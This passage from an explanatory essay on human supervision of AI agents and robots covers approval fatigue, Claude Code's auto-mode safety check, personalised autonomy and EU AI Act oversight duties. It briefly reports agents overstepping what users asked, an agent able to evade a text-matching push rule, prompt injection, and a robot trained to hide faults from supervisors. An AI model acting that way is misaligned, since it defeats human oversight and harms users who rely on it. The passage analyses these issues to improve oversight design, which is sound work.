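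Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct the agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users objected to or corrected the agent's work after it had finished its turn for about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions raised the figure only to 50.2%. People may have little time to interrupt, since Anthropic found that half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

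### Learning or leaving

The curves in Anthropic's study compare the behaviour of more and less experienced users rather than tracking how each person changes. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and few beginners become such heavy users.

Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 of them always approve everything in advance while the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit and everyone else stays, advance approval rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their behavior. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would distinguish changes in their behavior from the effect of others quitting. Even then, some of the change might come from people who had always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to find the setting.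 Anthropic acknowledges that the product's default at the time, which required approval for each action, may have contributed in this way.

The averages also don't show how much users with equal experience differ from each other. A rate of 40% could mean that every experienced user approves everything in advance in two sessions out of five, or that two users in five always do and the rest never do. In the first case, designers need a mode that users can switch easily as their tasks change. In the second, they have more reason to fit the agent to each user.

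Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers is some evidence for the second case. The autonomy developers said they gave their agents varied much more between people than between activities, as in the student experiment on delegation. But the developers answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether these differences last. The sample was also not representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast.

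Developers in the same survey were hard to classify as simply careful or careless. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not.

### Knowing the subject

The number of sessions is a crude measure of experience, because someone can use an agent every day without understanding the work it does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures skill in the task's subject instead, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each session and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer could be a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language, while an accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert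 by knowing exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

An expert's prompt typically set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts let the agent do more between instructions, much as the experts in the CSIRO study gave the tunnel robot more time. However, when Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41%, compared with about 140% before the adjustment. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences in those factors.

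Skill mattered more when something went wrong. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Across all sessions, novices reached a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from basic competence. This suggests that designers could help novices more by showing them how to recover from problems than by restricting the agent.

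The ratings may exaggerate the effect of skill because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same record. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. The study also did not measure whether experts were better at catching dangerous commands.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

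A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive supervisor would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look at plans more closely than commands. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command that runs tests.

People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar behaviour outside Anthropic's data. Of 290 user reports, 80 involved people who had let the agent act without prompts, some to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not include enough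 information for people to make a decision. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

Fatigue makes it harder to personalise an agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may just be tired of the prompts. An agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to check in, as in *Hedwig*, could stop asking because the developer had begun approving prompts without reading them.

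### The August 2026 default and its test

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for.

To compare this check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their approvals. Approving the command had no harmful effect.

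The testers refused the dangerous command in 13.6% of cases, and auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the testers had less reason to be careful than most users do. They were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own files were at risk might catch more.

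The test also measures only missed failures, not needless interventions. But Anthropic had reported in March that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees' work, so the check's advantage does not come from blocking nearly everything.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not fall. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor chose the moment at random, those who saw it late may have been people who already clicked through prompts faster. Fatigue that builds up during a session also cannot explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on, so shorter sessions would not have made these testers reliable.

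### What the remaining 11% means

The check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. In auto mode, these commands would run without human approval. Adding human review would have helped little in this test, because testers refused only six of the 116, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, someone who reliably catches more than 89% by hand would be less safe relying on the check instead.

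The 11% is a share of dangerous commands, so the number that get through depends on how often the agent attempts one. At the rates in this test, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than manual review only if the agent attempted about eight times as many in auto mode. Anthropic reports that teams and enterprises using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase. But counting commands treats them all as equally harmful, and one deleted customer database could do more harm than hundreds of smaller accidents.

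The check's miss rate can differ from 11%. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of a series of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In the March evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In those real cases, a person may still have an advantage over the check, because users know what they meant and the check has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The August test did not measure this advantage, because its commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic called auto mode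 "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

### Independent evidence and critics

All these usage figures come from a company that sells the product and wants people to let it work for longer. Its evidence for the new default also includes a comparison that is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

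An independent experiment supports the view that human approval is a weak safeguard. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Policies that participants wrote in advance worked even worse than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not make them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points to the 11% that remains and worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded,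 but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to run a package that secretly steals data, and would rather keep dangerous tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

The Trajectory Labs result is also weaker evidence for the check than it first appears, because fewer than one in a thousand attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the check had few attacks left to stop.

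Jeroen Vonk, a consultant who had chosen auto mode himself in June, raises a different concern in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026). He points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

### Keeping another mode

Users can return to manual approval by pressing Shift+Tab, or make it the default in their settings. Administrators can choose the starting mode for their organisation or turn auto mode off. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal sessions in newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, but organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

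Users can also keep prompts only for the actions that worry them. A developer who fears publishing unfinished code can set a rule to make Claude Code ask before every "git push", the command that uploads changes, even in auto mode. The rule matches the text of the command, so the agent may get past it by writing the same command differently. Telling Claude "don't push" also makes the check block uploads, but the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation.

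The new default affects beginners most. In February, most of them approved actions one at a time and could learn from the prompts what the agent does. They now start with the kind of supervision that experienced users adopted gradually, and nobody has shown that beginners know when to interrupt. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, even though Anthropic described such questions in February as an important kind of oversight. Beginners who keep the default get fewer prompts and probably fewer questions, so they have to notice more of the agent's mistakes on their own.

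## Ways to design one system for many supervisors

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it chose one setting for a very mixed group of people and let them change it. Other designers adapt the system to groups of similar supervisors or to each person, or they select and train supervisors instead of changing the machine. Many products combine several of these approaches.

The delivery robot from the first example makes them easier to compare. Suppose a company employs many supervisors, who on average step in when the robot is 2.5 m from the wall. Their personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and each supervisor's distance varies from one approach to the next with a standard deviation of 1 m. These numbers are invented.

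### One cautious setting for everybody

The simplest approach is to have the robot turn early enough for nearly everyone. With these numbers, turning at 4.7 m would keep interruptions to about one approach in 40. The company needs no personal data, the setting works from the start, and engineers have only one behaviour to test.

A common setting makes the trip longer for everyone, including supervisors who would have accepted less room. But personal settings may not shorten it much. If the designers knew each person's average exactly and gave each the same one-in-40 rate, the robot would still have to turn at 4.5 m on average, because most of the margin covers each person's own variation. If that variation were 0.2 m instead of 1 m, the common setting would be 3.6 m and the personal ones would average 2.9 m. Before building personal settings, designers should therefore observe the same people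 repeatedly and compare how much they differ from each other with how much each person varies.

A cautious default fails when people find the caution annoying, as the Porsche commuters did. *Facilitating operator interaction with quality of surveillance multi-robot systems*, a dissertation on supervising drones, notes that operators step in more often when the autonomy falls short of their expectations, and that too many interventions can worsen workload, awareness and performance. Herrmann argues that if users have to intervene routinely, designers should reconfigure or replace the system.

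### Fitting to groups

Another approach sorts supervisors into groups and gives each group its own setting. Suppose the company's supervisors form two equal groups with averages of 2.1 m and 2.9 m, and a standard deviation of 0.3 m within each. Knowing a newcomer's group reduces the typical error in predicting their average from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, but putting them in the wrong group raises it to about 0.85 m. If the system misplaces more than one person in four, the common average is a better predictor. Chung and Yang's decision tree misplaced 30% of people, although it had to choose between three types rather than two.

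Liu and colleagues favour grouping drivers because a fully personal model needs more data than a carmaker can collect quickly from each new driver. Their two group models also predicted take-overs better than one model for everybody, with F1 scores of 0.47 for "confident" participants and 0.65 for "skeptical" ones, compared with 0.42 for the single model. Some of that improvement may reflect how often each group took over, since F1 tends to be higher for common events.

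Sorting people by how they react to failures also requires observing them after a failure. Liu and colleagues excluded participants whose car never braked badly, or did so only at the end of the drive, because they needed to see trust fall and recover. A system in a reliable car would lack this evidence about a new owner until the car first failed.

### Starting from the average

Personalisation sets the system from one supervisor's own behaviour. The obvious method is to average that person's interventions, but an average of two or three is mostly noise. Partial pooling starts from the population's average and moves towards the individual as data arrive:

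estimate = m + w(x − m), with w = n / (n + s²/t²)

Here m is the population mean, x is the person's own average over n interventions, s is the variation within one person and t is the spread between people. The weight w grows with the number of interventions, and it grows faster when each person is consistent or when people differ a lot from each other. In the example, s²/t² is 1/0.25, or 4. After four interventions that average 3.5 m, w is 4/8, so the estimate is 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0 m. After 36 interventions with the same average, w is 36/40 and the estimate is 3.4 m.

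| Interventions | Weight on the person | Estimate if they average 3.5 m | Typical error | Typical error of the person's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 m | 0.50 m | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.7 m | 0.45 m | 1.00 m |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 m | 0.35 m | 0.50 m |
| 12 | 0.75 | 3.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.29 m |
| 36 | 0.9 | 3.4 m | 0.16 m | 0.17 m |

A system that learns only from the individual supervisor needs more than four interventions before it does better than one that ignores the individual. Partial pooling, which starts from the average across supervisors and adjusts it to the individual, has a smaller typical error than either. Bhat's adaptive drone did not start from such an average in his second experiment. A system can also start from a group's average, which combines clustering with personalisation.

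Partial pooling works worst for unusual people. If someone's true average is 4 m, the system estimates about 3.25 m after four interventions, so that person keeps interrupting while the estimate catches up. If they need extra room because of a slow reaction or poor eyesight, the company should ask them about it instead of waiting for the data.

### Rare interventions and changing people

The time needed to collect 36 interventions depends on the job. The Porsche commuters made that many in about an hour of driving. Claude Code users, who interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, would need 400 to 720 turns. A supervisor who stops a delivery robot once a week would need more than eight months. A system also gets fewer interventions to learn from as it fits its supervisor better.

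The interventions a working robot collects are also a biased sample. For example, the closest distance a supervisor will tolerate might average 2.5 m, while the robot turns at 2 m. On approaches where the supervisor would have tolerated 1.5 m, the robot turns first and the log records no intervention. If the recorded interventions average 3.0 m, they overstate the supervisor's caution by half a metre.

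A better model also uses the approaches in which the supervisor doesn't intervene. Three of these in a row are about 11 times as likely from someone who intervenes at 1.5 m on average as from someone who intervenes at 2.5 m on average. Designers can instead make every approach end in an intervention by running a short calibration session in which a simulated robot keeps driving until the supervisor stops it. The Berkeley team collected about 40 interventions per person this way, although people may behave differently on the job than in a simulator.

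Old data become misleading when people learn. Suppose B has stepped in 36 times at an average of 3.5 m, then watches a training video and changes to 2.5 m. After four more interventions, the formula above still gives 3.3 m. If each new intervention reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the estimate is 3.0 m. However, this weighting makes the estimate less precise while B stays the same. Before the video, it would have given 3.2 m instead of 3.4 m.

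Some researchers model how users improve with practice. In *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Sellner, Simmons and Singh (2005) included a learning curve in their user model and ran experiments to find its shape. Their system predicts how well the person and the robot would each do a task, then assigns it to one of them. After every action, Milliken and Hollinger update the likelihood that the user is an expert, so a newcomer's rating can rise with practice.

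A system that does more on its own when a supervisor stops intervening could be responding to the supervisor's inattention, as with approval fatigue, rather than to learning.

### Trials of systems that adapt

*An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013) describes an early system that adjusted the robots' autonomy to the operator's skill. Several robots had to carry an object together without dropping it, and novices and experts differ greatly at steering robots in such tasks. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the CSIRO tunnel experiment, the system used k-means to classify operators by measurements such as completion time and how often they gave commands, then gave them more automatic help where they were weak. Novices used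 the stop command more often than experts did. The system did not account for operators improving, so it could keep helping them after they no longer needed it.

A follow-up, *Know Thy User* (Lewis and Sukthankar, 2014), compared this kind of adaptive interface with one that users configured themselves by demonstrating new commands. Lewis and Sukthankar tested each user's navigation, manipulation and coordination, and counted anyone above a threshold on two of the three as an expert. Which interface worked better depended mainly on the user's expertise. This supports fitting the interface to the person, but the two-out-of-three rule is crude. Someone who navigates and coordinates well but keeps dropping things would count as an expert and might lose the help they need with manipulation.

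*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed design with an adaptive one more directly. Participants steered a robot across an icy grid with holes and slippery squares. They recognised slippery squares 90% of the time in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot's sensors were right 75% of the time everywhere. The person chose each move, and the robot could carry it out, block it or make a different one. Because the robot was correcting the person, the experiment tested whether adapting to someone helps, not when they would step in.

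The fixed robot intervened when the next move led towards a known danger or a much longer route, and gave way if the person insisted. The adaptive robot estimated how likely each person was to go along with its corrections, simulated many possible continuations and picked the most promising action. Among the 25 people in the analysis, teams with the adaptive robot scored higher (p < 0.001), and 68% of participants preferred it, while 20% preferred the fixed one.

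The adaptive robot also planned further ahead, and that alone might explain the result. Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of planner without a model of the user, but only on simulated people. It did worse than the adaptive version, especially with unskilled users. This is some evidence that adaptation helps, although the researchers designed the simulated people themselves.

Neither the 2026 Porsche simulator study nor the 2026 PlowPilot trial tested one setting for all users, tuned on earlier users' data. This is the strongest and cheapest alternative to personalisation.

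### Letting supervisors set the controls

Supervisors can also adjust the system themselves. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agent systems and found several ways for users to do this. Users can pause the agent, take over its work, or write rules about when it must ask for approval. Some systems also let them inspect and edit what the agent has inferred about them. This works well with personalisation, because a supervisor can correct a wrong estimate at once instead of intervening repeatedly.

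User-set controls need little data, and the supervisor knows why the system behaves as it does. But setting them takes effort, and many people never change a default. People may also choose badly. About half of the students in Basu's study picked the wrong recording as their own driving style. In Natarajan's first experiment, teams scored highest on average when the robot took control, but most of the 29 participants liked that robot least. They preferred one that blocked a move and explained why, although the explanations did not significantly improve the score.

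Settings can also be too technical. Xu, Kalmbach and Dudek (2014) point out that tuning a robot's controller by hand is especially hard during a task and when the settings affect each other. Their robot tuned itself from the operator's steering corrections as it patrolled a boundary, so the operator could show what they wanted without knowing which setting to change.

Herrmann describes two ways to make user-set thresholds safer. One is to let a change expire, so that it is undone even if the user forgets. The other is to test the change on past cases. In his example, software warns a plant operator that a pump may fail when its pressure fluctuates. The operator could raise the level of fluctuation that triggers a warning, then check whether the software would still have warned of earlier pump failures. A robot supervisor could likewise test a shorter turning distance on recorded near misses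 before choosing it.

### Choosing and training supervisors

A company can also select its supervisors instead of changing the robot, but selection is hard to justify when the tests predict performance weakly. Given the correlation in the Pittsburgh search-and-rescue study, hiring only applicants who scored in the top half on the perspective-taking test would lower average workload by about 0.29 standard deviations, a modest gain for turning away half the applicants. Makers of cars and web agents cannot choose their users this way.

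Training is more promising where the cause is a false belief or a missing skill, as the CSIRO operators' experience suggests.

But a trainer has to ask why a supervisor intervenes early before treating it as a mistake, because the supervisor may have a good reason. If supervisor B stops the robot at 3 m because children play behind the wall, teaching B to wait until 2 m would reduce the early interventions in the log but make the corner more dangerous.

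### Several supervisors of one robot

If several people watch the same robot and any of them can stop it, they catch more failures than one supervisor would, but they also interrupt more. Two supervisors who use the threshold of 1 from the first section's table each miss 16% of dangerous cases and interrupt 16% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 2.5% of dangerous cases but interrupt 29% of safe ones. Their errors will be less independent if the company hires similar people and trains them alike, or if each relies on the other to watch.

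The robot could avoid needless interventions by staying inside every supervisor's safe set. The most cautious supervisor then determines the distance. With personal averages spread as above, the most cautious of five supervisors steps in at about 3.1 m on average, and the most cautious of 20 at about 3.4 m, so adding supervisors tends to lengthen the robot's path.

Sometimes no path satisfies every supervisor. In a passage 4 m wide between a wall and a row of parked cars, one supervisor might want the robot to stay 2.5 m from the wall in case a child runs out, while another might want it to stay 2 m from the cars in case a door opens. The robot could meet either request alone, but meeting both would require 4.5 m. It has to stop, find another street or alarm at least one supervisor.

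Taking the overlap of two separately computed safe sets can also count an unsafe state as safe. Suppose the robot is heading for the corner where the wall meets the cars. It may be in the first supervisor's safe set because it can still swerve left, away from the wall, and in the second's because it can still swerve right, away from the cars, but it cannot do both. The designers should first combine the forbidden regions and then compute one safe set for all of them.

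A robot that learns from a shared log may also suit neither supervisor. If A steps in at 1.8 m and B at 3 m equally often, the average distance in the log is 2.4 m. A robot that turns at 2.4 m still alarms B and takes a wider turn than A needs. The system therefore has to log who made each intervention and track who is on duty.

Giving each robot a single supervisor avoids conflicts between supervisors, but it also means that no second person is watching the robot. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) studied both arrangements in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, with pairs of operators who either controlled 12 robots each or shared all 24. Pairs with automatic path planning performed better than pairs who set each robot's route by hand, but there were signs that the automation weakened their awareness of the situation. Software that resolves conflicts between supervisors might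 have the same side effect.

### A fixed safety floor

Personal settings also need a limit. One option is a safety floor, a fixed minimum margin that supervisors can exceed but not reduce. The delivery robot can turn safely 1.5 m from the wall, so its designers might set the floor at 1.8 m to allow for sensor errors. B could then choose 3 m, but the system would reject a request for 1.6 m from any supervisor.

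The best reason for a floor is that other people bear much of the risk, as pedestrians do when a car speeds. A floor also limits the harm from bad data, because an estimate that is too low cannot take the robot below 1.8 m. It protects against deliberate misuse as well. Feng and colleagues warn that user-written rules could switch off an agent's built-in safeguards, and that the system would need to detect and remove such rules.

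However, a tighter setting is not always safer. B's wide turn might take the robot into a cycle lane. A car that brakes very early could surprise the driver behind, and if an agent asks for more approvals, its supervisor may give each request less attention. So the designers need to set a separate minimum safety level for each hazard. A supervisor who asks for more distance from the wall should get it only if enough room remains for cyclists.

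A rigid floor can also lead people to abandon the safeguard. The Porsche commuters pressed the accelerator when the car kept to the speed limit, and many Claude Code users turned off nearly all prompts. A robot stuck in front of a fire exit may need to pass closer to a wall than its minimum distance allows. In such cases, designers could let an authorised person lift the limit briefly, with a record of who did it and why.

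If the company sets the floor at 4.7 m, which suits nearly every supervisor, the floor acts as a cautious common default and leaves no room for personalisation. The company should base the floor on the robot's brakes, steering and sensors. The default can start higher, and supervisors can lower it as far as the floor. This works well for physical danger to others, but makes less sense for a shopping agent's spending limit, because users risk their own money and should be able to raise the limit.

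### Fewer alarms or fewer warnings

A robot that avoids alarming its supervisor can make the remaining alarms more useful. In the Berkeley model, if the robot turns where its supervisor expects whenever it detects an obstacle, it crosses the supervisor's line only when it has failed to detect one.

That benefit depends on supervisors still being able to see when a robot is faulty. Suppose 100 trips include five faults, and supervisors notice 90% of them from the robot's jerky motion. On average, they make 4.5 justified interventions and miss 0.5 faults. The designers then train the robot to cause fewer interventions, and it learns to move smoothly even when its sensors fail. If supervisors now notice only 40% of faults, they make two justified interventions and miss three faults. A company that counts only interventions would record the drop as an improvement. The trust bonus in the Michigan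 drone experiment created a similar incentive.

Personalisation can also hide information from the designers. If the robot learns to turn at 3.2 m for B, B stops intervening, and the log no longer contains the repeated stops that might have led somebody to ask about the corner. But the children are still there when A is on duty and the robot turns at 2 m. The company should therefore ask B for a reason before it adapts the robot and, if the reason is a real hazard, make the change for every supervisor.

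Fault warnings should be separate from driving style. The robot can turn earlier for B, but a blocked camera should trigger the same warning for everybody. The company can test whether supervisors still notice failures by planting some in a simulator, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

A system can also require its supervisor to pay attention during sensitive work. Some agents in Feng and colleagues' sample have a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise directly while the agent handles email or banking. Feng and colleagues note that people can watch a screen without paying attention, and that starting this mode too often interrupts the work.

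### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but leaves the choice between common and personal settings open. Article 14 concerns design. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

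- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

A robot trained only to avoid alarming people would fit badly with the first two points. The last point is harder than it sounds for a software agent. Feng and colleagues point out that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should abort at once, finish its current step or undo what it has done.

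Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must therefore by law do some selection and training, however well the system adapts. They must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which gives providers a reason to state how far supervisors may change the settings.

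These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

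Many of the systems in the experiments would fall outside both articles. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law. A coding or shopping agent counts as high-risk only if its purpose is on the list, and someone who uses an agent privately is not a deployer.

The Act also sets a minimum number of supervisors for one listed use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border work. Either person can therefore block a false match, but also a correct one.
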